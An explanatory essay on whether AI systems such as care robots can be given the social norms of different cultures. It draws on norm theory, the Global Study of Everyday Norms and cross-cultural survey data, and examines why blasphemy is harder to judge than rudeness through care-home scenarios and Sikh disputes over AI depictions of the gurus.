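# Can a machine be given the social norms of different cultures, including what counts as blasphemy?

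## What does a machine have to judge when it judges behaviour?

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what behaviour is acceptable. They cover greetings, dress, noise, humour, and what people may say about the dead or about God, and they differ between countries and often between neighbours. Engineers who build assistants and robots for everyday settings have to account for them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling point out in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) that a system that misjudges these norms can disrupt the interaction it is meant to support.

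Suppose the shared lounge of a care home in England has a care robot, which is a robot that assists people who need care or keeps them company. This one converses using a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. One afternoon a resident asks it to play a comedy he has liked for forty years, in which many of the jokes mock a deity. Christian, Hindu and Muslim residents are sitting around him, along with several who have no religion. Nobody has objected, because nobody else has heard the request yet. The robot can play the film, decline, ask the others or suggest something else, and the residents may judge it for any of these choices.

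### Norms and expectations

A norm is easy to confuse with a habit. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes them by asking what people would do if their expectations of others changed. She would keep brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

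On her definition, a rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P when a large enough part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies in S. They also prefer to conform to R in S, but only if they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). Some also need to believe that the others may punish a breach.

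So a rule is a norm only for particular people in a particular kind of situation, and a norm can exist even when hardly anyone visibly follows it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. They knew the norm of reciprocity well and arranged their lives to avoid triggering it. Prohibitions raise a similar difficulty, because when people respect one there is nothing to observe. If the robot's log for the past year contains no comedy about a god, the residents may have a firm rule against such films, or perhaps nobody wanted to watch one.

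A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition, which includes etiquette, is more convenient for thinking about machines than Bicchieri's narrower one. She keeps the term for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, and counts etiquette among conventions, where people mostly just want to do as others do. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of putting the fork to the left of the plate.

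*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. The psychologists put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital's parking garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. Americans widely disapprove of littering, and the experiment did not change that, but 41 per cent of the visitors dropped the handbill when the experimenters had strewn the floor with litter, compared with 11 per cent when they had cleaned it. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, drawing their attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54 per cent against 6 per cent.

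The evidence looks weaker for a subtler prediction, that one piece of litter on otherwise clean ground makes people litter less. In the first two experiments the drop in littering was too small to be statistically significant, and FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which even a single piece could lead people to break the rule. The main effect of a clean or dirty setting held up.

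A machine can most easily count what people do. If the lounge television shows irreverent comedies most evenings, the robot has good evidence of a descriptive norm but rather poor evidence of approval, because half the room may have disliked the comedies and said nothing. People also mistake compliance for approval. Bicchieri describes groups in which each member privately dislikes a custom, assumes the others follow it out of conviction, and keeps quiet, which misleads the others in the same way.

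Approval also depends on the setting. Laughter suits a party but not a funeral, so a judgement of laughter in general would be of little use. Researchers therefore ask about situated behaviours, meaning behaviours in particular settings. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), which paired each of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and singing, with each of 10 situations, such as a library, a bus and a funeral. The study's 25,422 participants in 90 societies each rated some of the 150 combinations, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

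*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) explains that ratings of this kind measure the injunctive side of norms. Its results also illustrate what is lost when the setting is ignored. Averaged over a range of common situations, praying audibly scored 3.40, between belching (3.25) and playing cards (3.53), while talking scored 7.06. A care robot that relied on this average would misjudge prayer at a deathbed.

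The machine has to judge playing this film aloud in the lounge, in front of these people. Playing it in the resident's own bedroom with the door shut is a different situated behaviour, and may well deserve a different verdict.

### Rude, wrong or blasphemous

People can agree that an act is out of place but object to it for different reasons. The GSEN survey asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that no one would disapprove. There was no separate option for a religious objection, which is reasonable for a study of eating, talking and reading newspapers. But a low rating for the comedy could reflect any of these complaints, or a religious one, and a reader could not tell which from the number alone. "Negative" covers breaches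 of etiquette, moral wrongs and religious offences, including blasphemy, which is an insult to what a religious community holds sacred and is a crime in some states.

Psychologists have a test for sorting such complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces it to Elliot Turiel, who from the 1970s asked children whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places and times. Children typically say that hitting another child is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, and give the harm as their reason. They say that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Most children respond differently to the two kinds of case by age four.

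The residents would answer the same questions differently. One who has no religion may object to the film as a matter of etiquette, because it will upset the people beside him, and drop the objection as soon as they say they don't mind. A devout resident may hold that mocking God is wrong in any room, even if a manager permits it. Her answers fit the pattern that Turiel took as the sign of a moral judgement, although she may not mention harm, injustice or rights, which he also expected moral judgements to concern. Someone else may regard the rule as a duty of his own faith that doesn't bind outsiders.

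Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected to Turiel's definition, arguing that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters. According to an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, Shweder's point is that in some cultures following religious custom is itself a moral duty. Etiquette is also hard to classify. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, convention and conventional morality* that Turiel's concept of convention is so narrow that most ordinary etiquette falls outside it, in a mixed region between the conventional and the moral.

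For Bicchieri, whether a rule is a social or a moral norm depends on people's attitudes to it, so "no jokes about God in the lounge" can be a social norm for one resident and a moral norm for another. A non-religious resident follows it as long as his neighbours do and expect him to, while a devout resident would follow it even if everyone around her were blaspheming.

The kind of complaint affects which remedies will work. Eriksson and colleagues remark in their American study that unwelcome loud noise bothers people everywhere, whereas offence to religious sensitivities depends on who the bystanders are. Turning down the volume deals with noise but does little for a resident who thinks the jokes insult her god. Headphones would satisfy her only if she objects to hearing the jokes, rather than to their being played at all.

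### Four steps, each of which can fail alone

To behave acceptably in the lounge, the robot has to perceive what happened, work out which community's norms apply, judge the act by those norms, and choose a response. People do much of this without noticing. Bicchieri describes how they quickly search for cues, then compare the situation with ones they remember, which brings the relevant rule to mind. The psychologist Bertram Malle, in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), writes that sensory cues, learned from earlier encounters, activate the norms for a given place, person or situation. A machine needs some substitute for that experience at every step.

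Perception fails if the robot's film catalogue lists the comedy as a religious drama because it is set among priests and full of prayers. The robot may then be right about the residents' beliefs, predict correctly that they would welcome a religious drama, and still play them the comedy.

The choice of community can go wrong even when the robot has identified the film. The robot might go by the tastes of British television viewers in general instead of those of the dozen people in the room, or assume that a man is Muslim because of his surname. A language model can also default to a community that nobody selected. Eriksson and colleagues asked four language models to rate the 150 GSEN scenarios without naming a society. Three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The answers were not distinctively close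 to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models were defaulting to their own estimates of American norms. Malle thought the choice of community fairly easy. He argued that a robot, like a newborn child, should learn the norms of its community, and that a robot for elder care need only learn how to behave in a senior home. But the lounge is in a senior home, and the people in it belong to several communities.

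Judgement fails when the robot considers the right people but is wrong about what offends them. It predicts that the Hindu residents will take offence at the film, though they have seen it twice and enjoyed it, and fails to predict that a Christian resident will find it painful. Better information about those residents would fix this error, but not an error in the film catalogue.

Or the robot may get all of that right and correctly predict that the film would hurt two residents, but then tell the whole room that it cannot play the film because Mrs Khan is a Muslim, which might well upset her more than the film would have.

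A good outcome can also hide a fault. If a robot declines because its speech recogniser returned the wrong title, it has spared the two residents by luck and may not spare them next week. A care home that counted only complaints would miss the fault.

### What "encode" can mean

Encoding a norm can mean writing a rule by hand. The manager or a programmer might specify that the robot must not play anything in the lounge that the catalogue marks as religious satire. Staff can read such a rule, argue about it and change it. But it covers only what its author foresaw, and it would stop the film even on an afternoon when everyone present wanted to see it.

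Encoding can also mean learning from data, where the system extracts a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. Language models learn a good deal about norms this way from their training text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' predictions with American ratings of 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations. Each scenario received about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The models came closer to the collective judgement than most individual participants did. This is a strong result for one country, but it doesn't show how well the same models do elsewhere.

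Malle suggested that robots learn more as children do, by observing regularities, seeing how severely people respond when someone breaks them, and taking instruction. Since no robot could spend years in a family, he proposed showing it film and television, with people to help it categorise what it saw. Instruction is difficult because most rules apply in the context where somebody states them and not necessarily in others, so a robot that is told "not in here" also has to record where it was told.

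A user can also give the system the norm at the moment of use, without rewriting or retraining it. The 2026 study supplied context in this way by naming a society in the prompt, the text that a user gives a model. In the lounge, a carer could tell the robot each morning who is likely to be there and what they have asked to be spared. This works well when the people in the room change, as long as the carer knows the residents and the model uses what she tells it properly. A working robot would probably combine the methods, with a few written rules, a general background from training and the carer's note for the day.

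### "They condemn it" and "it is wrong"

However a machine is given a norm, a claim about what a group condemns is different from a claim about what is wrong. Someone can accept the description "These residents condemn mocking God" and still reject the verdict "Mocking God is wrong." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* treats it as obvious that one can describe the moralities of various groups without making any normative claim. Relativists and their opponents dispute whether there is more to being wrong than being condemned by some group, but the two sentences differ in meaning on any ordinary reading.

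Even specialists can miss the difference. The encyclopedia's entry on the moral/conventional distinction criticises some psychologists for offering evidence that a judgement is moral rather than conventional, then writing as though they had shown it to be true. A talking robot can make the same mistake. "Some people here may find this film offensive to their faith" is a prediction that the residents could confirm or correct, whereas "This film is offensive" judges the film and, by implication, the man who asked for it. He may agree with the prediction and still want to know why his neighbours' standard should decide what he watches.

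## How much do norms differ between and within countries?

Researchers can measure how far a person's standards differ from those of their neighbours, but they usually compare whole countries. The largest such study so far is GSEN, which Eriksson and colleagues carried out between July 2023 and May 2024. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the team's own account, nearly 150 researchers on six continents took part.

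### How the survey worked

The researchers took twelve behaviours from an older study: arguing, laughing out loud, swearing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining and eating. They added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The ten situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a city pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. Participants rated each combination of behaviour and situation on a six-step scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 (least appropriate) to +2.5 (most appropriate). On average, 54 people in each society rated each combination, and their mean rating served as that society's norm.

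Most participants were young, with an average age of 27. Fifty-five per cent said they were students, 23.5 per cent said they were not, and the rest gave no answer. Local teams recruited them through email, social media and survey companies, so these are convenience samples and may not represent their countries.

Eriksson and colleagues checked the samples against nationally representative surveys of values. Across 61 societies, the two sources correlated at 0.81 for strength of religious belief and 0.72 for acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, where 1 would be a perfect match. In their later paper on language models, they report that averages for students alone correlate at 0.98 with averages for the full sample. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because students make up most of the full sample. We learn little from either check about people in their eighties.

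### Similar rankings, different levels

People in very different societies rank the 150 combinations similarly. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Eriksson says that people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate when walking down the street. Ratings vary far more between combinations within one society than between societies for the same combination. Among Americans, Eriksson and colleagues found average ratings of 3.08 for swearing, 4.37 for flirting and 6.82 for laughing on a scale from 0 to 9.

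The levels do differ, however. Participants in some societies rated almost everything higher, and societies also differed on particular behaviours in ways that overall permissiveness doesn't explain. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will probably find the norms for mundane behaviours similar to those at home, though somewhat stricter if the new society is less individualistic.

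Agreement on everyday norms would help a robot that serves lunch, but the amount of agreement a study finds depends on its list of items. Including both funerals and parties will produce large differences between situations in any society, and a list of eating, talking and reading leaves out many things communities quarrel over, such as dress, alcohol and food taboos.

It also leaves out religious insult. The nearest item is "curse/swear", which the researchers defined as using foul language. Some participants may have been thinking of oaths in God's name and others of sexual swearwords, but their ratings can't be separated. The questionnaire's section on moral values did mention violating a religious rule, but the team in Kuwait had to drop that item, along with those on kissing and flirting, to satisfy local ethics reviewers. So the most sensitive questions can go unasked in the places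 where the answers might differ most. A robot's designer cannot look up the comedy in GSEN or safely infer its rating from the one for swearing.

### Care, liberty and purity

To explain the differences, Eriksson and colleagues used moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic intuitions. The theory classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Participants answered nine dilemmas that set one kind against the other, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies whose members tended to put the individual first scored high on "individualistic morality". Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

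The researchers then linked these values to people's complaints about behaviour. They expected societies that prize liberty to be more permissive in general. They also expected societies that care less about purity to be more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, and those that care more about harm to individuals to be stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

For this to work, people in different societies have to see the same behaviours as vulgar or inconsiderate, and they largely do. When the researchers split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity and 0.92 for inconsiderateness. Almost everyone associates kissing in a job interview with vulgarity and laughing out loud in a library with inconsiderateness. Societies differ in how much these complaints count against the behaviour.

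Some of the complaints also depend more on the setting than others. The behaviour itself accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in perceived vulgarity, but only 40 per cent for inconsiderateness. A machine could often make an inconsiderate act acceptable by moving it to another place or time, but this would help less with a vulgar act.

The predictions about permissiveness held up, but the effects varied greatly in size. Individualistic morality accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in overall permissiveness between 71 societies, according to a chart in Eriksson and colleagues' published paper. Each extra point on the values scale went with a rise of 0.28 points in the average rating. The gap between Ethiopia's and Sweden's values scores therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 points in the average rating, on a scale that spans five points.

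The more specific effects were much weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a change in ratings of 0.13 standard deviations for overall permissiveness, 0.02 for the extra tolerance of vulgar behaviour, and −0.05 and −0.06 for the two measures of extra strictness about inconsiderate behaviour. With more than half a million ratings, even very small effects are statistically significant. These effects help to explain a pattern across the world, but they would hardly help a robot to predict what one person thinks of one act.

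The results held after controlling for national income and for geographical and linguistic closeness between societies. But the same participants supplied both the values and the ratings, so if a country's participants were unusually liberal for that country, they would raise both numbers and make the link look stronger than it is.

Across the survey's 150 combinations, the behaviours that participants thought were common also tended to be the ones they thought were appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. People in more individualistic societies judged uncommon behaviour more harshly. The researchers suggest that this is because people who rely less on traditional authorities take more of their cues from what others usually do.

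### Twenty years of change

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues collected the data for the older study between 2000 and 2003, so the comparison spans about twenty years. The table gives the average change across 22 societies, in points on the five-point range, for some of the twelve behaviours that both studies covered.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
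|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Swearing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points overall, so the paper's title, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, makes the trend sound larger than it was. The changes for single behaviours matter more. The rise in permissiveness for crying is more than half the gap in general permissiveness that the model gives between Ethiopia and Sweden.

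The model showed people becoming stricter about vulgar behaviour, which goes against the theory, because they should have become more relaxed if purity is losing its importance. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may now object to public vulgarity because it offends others, even if they mind it less themselves. Of their examples, flirting fits well, but the average rating for swearing went up slightly. With only two points in time, nobody can tell whether any of these changes was gradual or happened in the last few years.

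### Tight and loose societies

Gelfand and her colleagues designed the older study, *Differences between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), to answer a different question, and it covered 33 societies. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *We're getting more tolerant*, they proposed a spectrum from tight cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who deviate from them, to loose cultures, which have weaker norms and more tolerance.

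The GSEN results suggest that a robot using one tightness score per country would make systematic errors about how cautiously to behave. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema have looser norms about laughing in the park. With a single score, the robot would be too cautious in the park or too noisy in the cinema. More individualistic societies are looser in general, but less so when a behaviour disturbs other people.

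Tightness also describes a society, and individuals in a tight society can be easygoing. In *On kissing in elevators and flirting in the office*, Van Egmond cautions researchers against generalising such findings to every member of a group.

### Variation between groups and within them

The more a country's people disagree with each other, the less its average reveals about them. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that takes this into account, the cultural fixation index, which they adapted from population genetics. It is the share of the total variance that is between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone within each group agrees and the groups differ.

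In a hypothetical pair of countries with equal populations, 60 per cent of people in one and 40 per cent in the other think it acceptable to play the comedy in a shared lounge. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. That is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, in the combined population and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, within each country. The difference of 0.01 is the variance between the countries, and dividing it by 0.25 gives an index of 0.04.

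The majorities in the two countries disagree about the film, but 96 per cent of the variation in opinion is between people of the same country. A robot that guessed a stranger's opinion from his nationality would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it tossed a coin. If the shares were 90 and 10 per cent instead, the index would be 0.64 and the robot would be right 90 per cent of the time.

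GSEN's main finding, that situations matter more than societies, does not show how much people in one society disagree about the same act, but a rough estimate is possible. In their paper on language models, Eriksson and colleagues calculate that about a fifth of the variance between the societies' averages is due to chance in who answered. An average of 54 answers has a fifty-fourth of the variance of single answers, so the variance within a society must be roughly eleven times the variance between the averages. This puts the index at about 0.07 for a typical item, or somewhat higher, because a few societies had far fewer participants. The figure is only approximate, since careless answers will have inflated the apparent disagreement within societies. Still, it suggests that the great majority of the variation in opinion about any one item is between people in the same society.

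### Can a country stand in for a person?

The borders between societies aren't always obvious. The GSEN researchers counted Martinique separately from France, of which it is a part, and combined several Caribbean countries into one society. Countries that share a language can also have different norms. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings.

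Religious belief varies within countries as well as between them. Societies with stronger belief in God scored much lower on individualistic morality, with a correlation of −0.83. That correlation is between the averages of societies, so it doesn't prove that the devout resident in the lounge will be stricter than her non-religious neighbour, though she may well be. A national average can also hide a sharp difference between a capital city and the countryside.

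Differences between generations matter particularly in a care home. In their American study, Eriksson and colleagues compared recent ratings with ones that other psychologists had collected from college students about fifty years earlier. Behaviours that tend to be loud or aggressive, or to take up a lot of space, had become less acceptable. Someone who was a student then is about seventy now, and may have kept the standards of their youth or changed with everyone else. We can't tell which from a national average of people in their twenties.

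Migrants' norms are even harder to predict by country. A woman who left Pakistan in 1975 may still hold the norms she grew up with, although people in Pakistan have since revised them. She may also follow English customs in the lounge and Pakistani ones when her family visits. If the robot relies on either country's norms, it will be wrong about her part of the time.

In *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) tested whether nationality or personal values predicted how much people included a robot in a game. They recruited English and Chinese participants online and analysed the results of 115 of them. The participants first filled in a questionnaire on collectivism, which covers loyalty to one's group, sensitivity to its influence and a preference for harmony. They then played a computer game of catch with two other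 players, a man called Davide and a humanoid robot called iCub. Whenever they received the ball, they had half a second to choose whom to throw it to.

The more collectivist participants threw the ball to the robot more often. Each extra point on the collectivism scale raised the odds of choosing the robot by about 16 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that this relation differed between English and Chinese participants.

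The title claims rather more than that. The paper does not separately estimate how much nationality mattered for the throws, and nationality did matter in other results. Chinese participants saw the robot and the man as less close to each other than English participants did. Chinese participants who more readily attributed a mind to robots also threw to iCub less often, but English participants did not show this pattern. Marchesi and colleagues also had to discard 43 per cent of the throws because participants had reacted implausibly fast. Including a robot in a game is also very different from judging whether someone has behaved badly.

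*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sets this experiment beside one in which Americans and Chinese people differed over how independently a robot should act. It also reports a survey of 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile, which found that many ethical concerns about care robots were common to all three countries, though people interpreted and ranked them differently. A person's country is therefore of some use as a first guess when the robot has nothing better to go on, but keeping that guess after the person contradicts it would be stereotyping.

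### What a store of norms would need

An engineer who gives the care robot a store of norms to consult could include country averages, but should also include the norms of religious communities, regions and generations, since a resident belongs to several of these groups at once. Each entry should state whom the researchers asked. The label "England: acceptable" would be wrong if they asked students in Cardiff, which is in Wales, and if they asked pensioners in Leeds, it might not apply to other people in England.

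An entry should also record the spread of the answers. On GSEN's original scale from 1 to 6, an average of 3.5 can mean that everyone answered 3 or 4 and nobody feels strongly, or that half the people answered 1 and the other half 6. The robot could play the film for the first group without much worry, but playing it for the second would delight half of them and appal the rest. If the store kept only averages, the robot would treat both groups the same way.

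Norms also change over time. A robot that relied on ratings from 2003 would be too strict about a resident who cries in public and too lenient about one who flirts with the staff. Because norms for different behaviours have moved in different directions, the engineer could not correct old ratings by making every entry a little more permissive, and someone would have to ask people for new ones.

These demands conflict, because dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer answers in each. GSEN is a very large survey, but it has only about 54 answers per item in a typical society. Dividing those among four religious groups and three generations would leave four or five answers for each combination, far too few to estimate an average, let alone a spread. A survey big enough to describe elderly Hindus in one English town would be very expensive, but a carer could quickly ask the dozen people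 in a care home lounge.

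## Why is blasphemy harder to encode than rudeness?

Rudeness depends largely on who is present, so a carer can ask the dozen people in a care home lounge what they would find rude and act on their answers. Asking them whether a comedy is blasphemous settles less, because a devout resident may believe that its jokes insult God, whose view the carer cannot learn by asking the residents.

To predict whether someone will judge a remark blasphemous, a machine needs information about what that person's community holds sacred, who may say what about it, and for what purpose. The words of the remark contain little of this information.

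### Blasphemy and its neighbours

The US Commission on International Religious Freedom defines blasphemy as "the act of insulting or showing contempt or lack of reverence for God". But many disputes concern prophets, gurus, scriptures or communion wafers, so it is more useful to define blasphemy broadly, as speech or conduct that a religious community regards as an insult to what it holds sacred. Under this definition, someone can call a film blasphemous to Catholics without being Catholic or agreeing with them.

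Several other offences are easy to mistake for blasphemy. Heresy is a belief that a community's authorities reject as a distortion of its doctrine, and a heretic may be reverent. Apostasy is leaving a religion, which people can do without speaking against it. Sacrilege is the misuse of a sacred object or place, such as stealing from an altar. Profanity is coarse or irreverent language, and a man who shouts "Jesus Christ!" when he drops a cup on his foot usually doesn't mean to say anything about Jesus. Hatred of believers is aimed at people, so "Get the Muslims out of the lounge" attacks the Muslim residents themselves, whereas "God is a fraud" insults what they worship.

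Statistics often combine blasphemy with apostasy. Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026) gives 12 countries where a court can impose a death sentence for apostasy or blasphemy. Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws* names only five where blasphemy can carry a death sentence: Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Mauritania and Brunei. The figures come from different organisations and years, so apostasy may not explain the whole gap, but a machine that took 12 as the number for blasphemy alone would be misreading the figure.

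### One sentence, five changes

Suppose Mrs Khan has been praying in the lounge for her sick brother. The man who likes the comedy says to her with a smirk, "God must be asleep." She would probably call this blasphemous, because he has mocked God and the Quran states that neither drowsiness nor sleep overtakes Him.

What the sentence means depends on who says it. A Hindu resident who worships Vishnu might say the same sentence in August. In his tradition, Vishnu sleeps for about four months of the year and devotees celebrate the day he wakes, so the man would be talking about the religious calendar. A speaker's standing matters too. The home's chaplain could open a sermon on unanswered prayer with these words, and the congregation would wait to hear what came next.

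The same words could also have a different intent. The first man might have just buried his wife and be speaking in grief. Jews and Christians still recite Psalm 44, in which the speaker asks God, "why sleepest thou?" The robot might be able to tell from the man's tone that he isn't joking, but not if its speech recogniser passes on only the words.

A joke can stop being rude when the audience changes, yet still be blasphemous. If a man tells a joke about God to an old friend who laughs, and nobody else hears, he has not been rude to anyone. A religious person who learned of the joke might still say that he had insulted God, because she believes God heard it.

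It can be worse if he says it aloud during a service in the home's chapel, because he also disturbs the worship. Residents with no religion would probably object too.

Finally, a nurse asks the robot what he said to upset Mrs Khan, and the robot repeats the sentence. Philosophers call this mentioning words instead of using them, and few people would accuse the robot of mocking God. But some traditions limit even quotation. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, describes blasphemy trials in which the witnesses used a substitute for God's name until the end. The judges then cleared the room and asked the chief witness to repeat exactly what he had heard, and when he did, they stood and tore their clothes.

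A machine can also give offence by misquoting scripture. The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over wrong information on Gurbani* describes a letter from the SGPC (Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee), the elected body that manages Sikh temples in Punjab, to the operators of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other systems. The committee's president complained that such systems were presenting verses of Sikh scripture wrongly, and called this "sacrilege".

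A filter that reads only the text would classify "God must be asleep" the same way every time. A programmer could add a rule for each circumstance, but applying those rules would require knowing the man's religion, whether he was bereaved, who was listening and why he spoke. It would also require identifying the speaker correctly. *Violence originated from Facebook* (2018) describes how a mob in Pabna, Bangladesh, vandalised more than 25 Hindu houses in 2013 after blaming a boy for a Facebook page he had no link to.

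### Who may speak for a tradition?

Even with all these facts, a machine would need to know whose judgement counts as the community's. Many Muslim scholars forbid images of Muhammad, yet Muslim painters in Persia and the Ottoman Empire made them for Muslim patrons, sometimes veiling his face. In 2022 a lecturer at Hamline University in Minnesota showed her class a medieval painting of Muhammad. A Muslim student complained, an administrator called the act Islamophobic, and the university did not renew the lecturer's contract. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, an American organisation, defended the lecturer. A machine that had learned "Muslims forbid images of Muhammad" might have predicted the student's complaint but not that a Muslim organisation would defend the lecturer.

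No office can settle the matter for all Muslims. Sikhs have something closer to a central authority in the SGPC and the Akal Takht, their highest seat of temporal authority, but the rule on portraying the gurus, the founders of the faith, has still changed over time. According to ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction*, the SGPC resolved in 2003 that actors must not play the gurus. In 2014 it allowed an animated film about the four sons of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth guru. A sub-committee extended the ban to animation in 2019. In December 2022 the SGPC banned portrayals of the gurus and their families in all films "till further decision", because Sikhs kept objecting to them.

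In May 2025 the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, who had over 28 million followers, published a 25-minute AI-generated animation about Guru Gobind Singh and the Sikh warrior Banda Singh Bahadur. Although he presented them as heroes and described the video as educational, Sikh organisations demanded its removal and criminal action against him, and he took it down.

Some Sikh critics objected to details that Rathee could have corrected. Professor Amarjit Singh listed among the mistakes that the war flags were green, which is not a Sikh colour, and that the young guru wept for his father, which he thought inappropriate. The SGPC's president said that such portrayals violate Sikh principles, an objection that no correction could have met because it applied to the medium itself. Painted portraits of the gurus hang in many Sikh homes, so a machine could not infer this rule from a general ban on pictures.

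The reasons for the rule are also disputed. Another scholar, Dharam Singh, supports the ban on actors because no actor can be like a guru and because the actor will go on to play other roles. The second reason does not apply to AI video, since an animated figure does not go on to other roles. Dharam Singh thought that the SGPC had become too strict, though he accepted that it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who objected.

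On 28 December 2025 the Akal Takht prohibited the use of AI, animation or "cinematic imitation" to portray the gurus, their families, Sikh warriors and martyrs, and sacred ceremonies, according to Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025). The order also requires the SGPC's approval for any film about Sikh history. Some Sikhs thought the order came late. In Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru's and Sikh Shaheed's*, Malkeet Singh Bhawanigarh supports it but complains that the SGPC still shows the animated film about the four sons in villages, which he sees as a step towards idol worship.

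An engineer who recorded "Sikh authorities permit animated films about the gurus' families" in 2014 would therefore have had to delete the entry within a few years. Even an up-to-date entry would describe the official ruling, not what every Sikh thinks. In February 2026 the SGPC formed a panel of legal and technical experts whose tasks include contacting AI companies, Hindustan Times reported in *SGPC forms expert panel to curb AI misuse hurting Sikh sentiments*.

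AI also makes it harder to establish that an offence took place. The Tribune's *SGPC demands CM Mann’s resignation over controversial video row* (2026) concerns a video that led the Akal Takht to order a social boycott of Punjab's chief minister, Bhagwant Singh Mann. By the SGPC's account, Mann said the video was AI-generated, and the Akal Takht acted after two laboratories found no evidence that it was. The dispute then shifted to whether he was the man in the video. A machine could correctly classify what such a video shows without establishing whether anyone had done it.

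The OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025), a partly machine-written page from its monitor of AI incidents, says that depicting revered figures in a way the community considers offensive "constitutes a violation of religious rights". The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's text as its official view. The page moves from what a community condemns to what violates a right, and courts and human-rights bodies disagree about whether that step is valid.

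### What the law forbids

Organisations count blasphemy laws differently. The latest full count comes from the 2024 edition of the Freedom of Thought Report, an annual survey by a body representing humanists and atheists. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) gives the number as "at least 89 countries", while Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025) gives 91 for the same edition. Both say the laws affect 57 per cent of the world's population. The figure of 91 equals the sum of 12 countries with a death penalty, 60 with prison sentences and 19 with fines or other administrative sanctions. The first two groups include penalties for apostasy. Humanists UK reports that the following edition lists 65 countries where someone could go to prison for blasphemy.

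USCIRF (2023) listed 95 countries that criminalise insults to religious feelings, figures or symbols. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* counted 79, and *Respecting Rights?* (Fiss and Getgen Kestenbaum, 2017) counted 71. The differences may partly reflect broader or narrower definitions, rather than new laws in two dozen states. The humanists' count includes "de facto" blasphemy laws, which punish people for hurting religious feelings but may never use the word "blasphemy".

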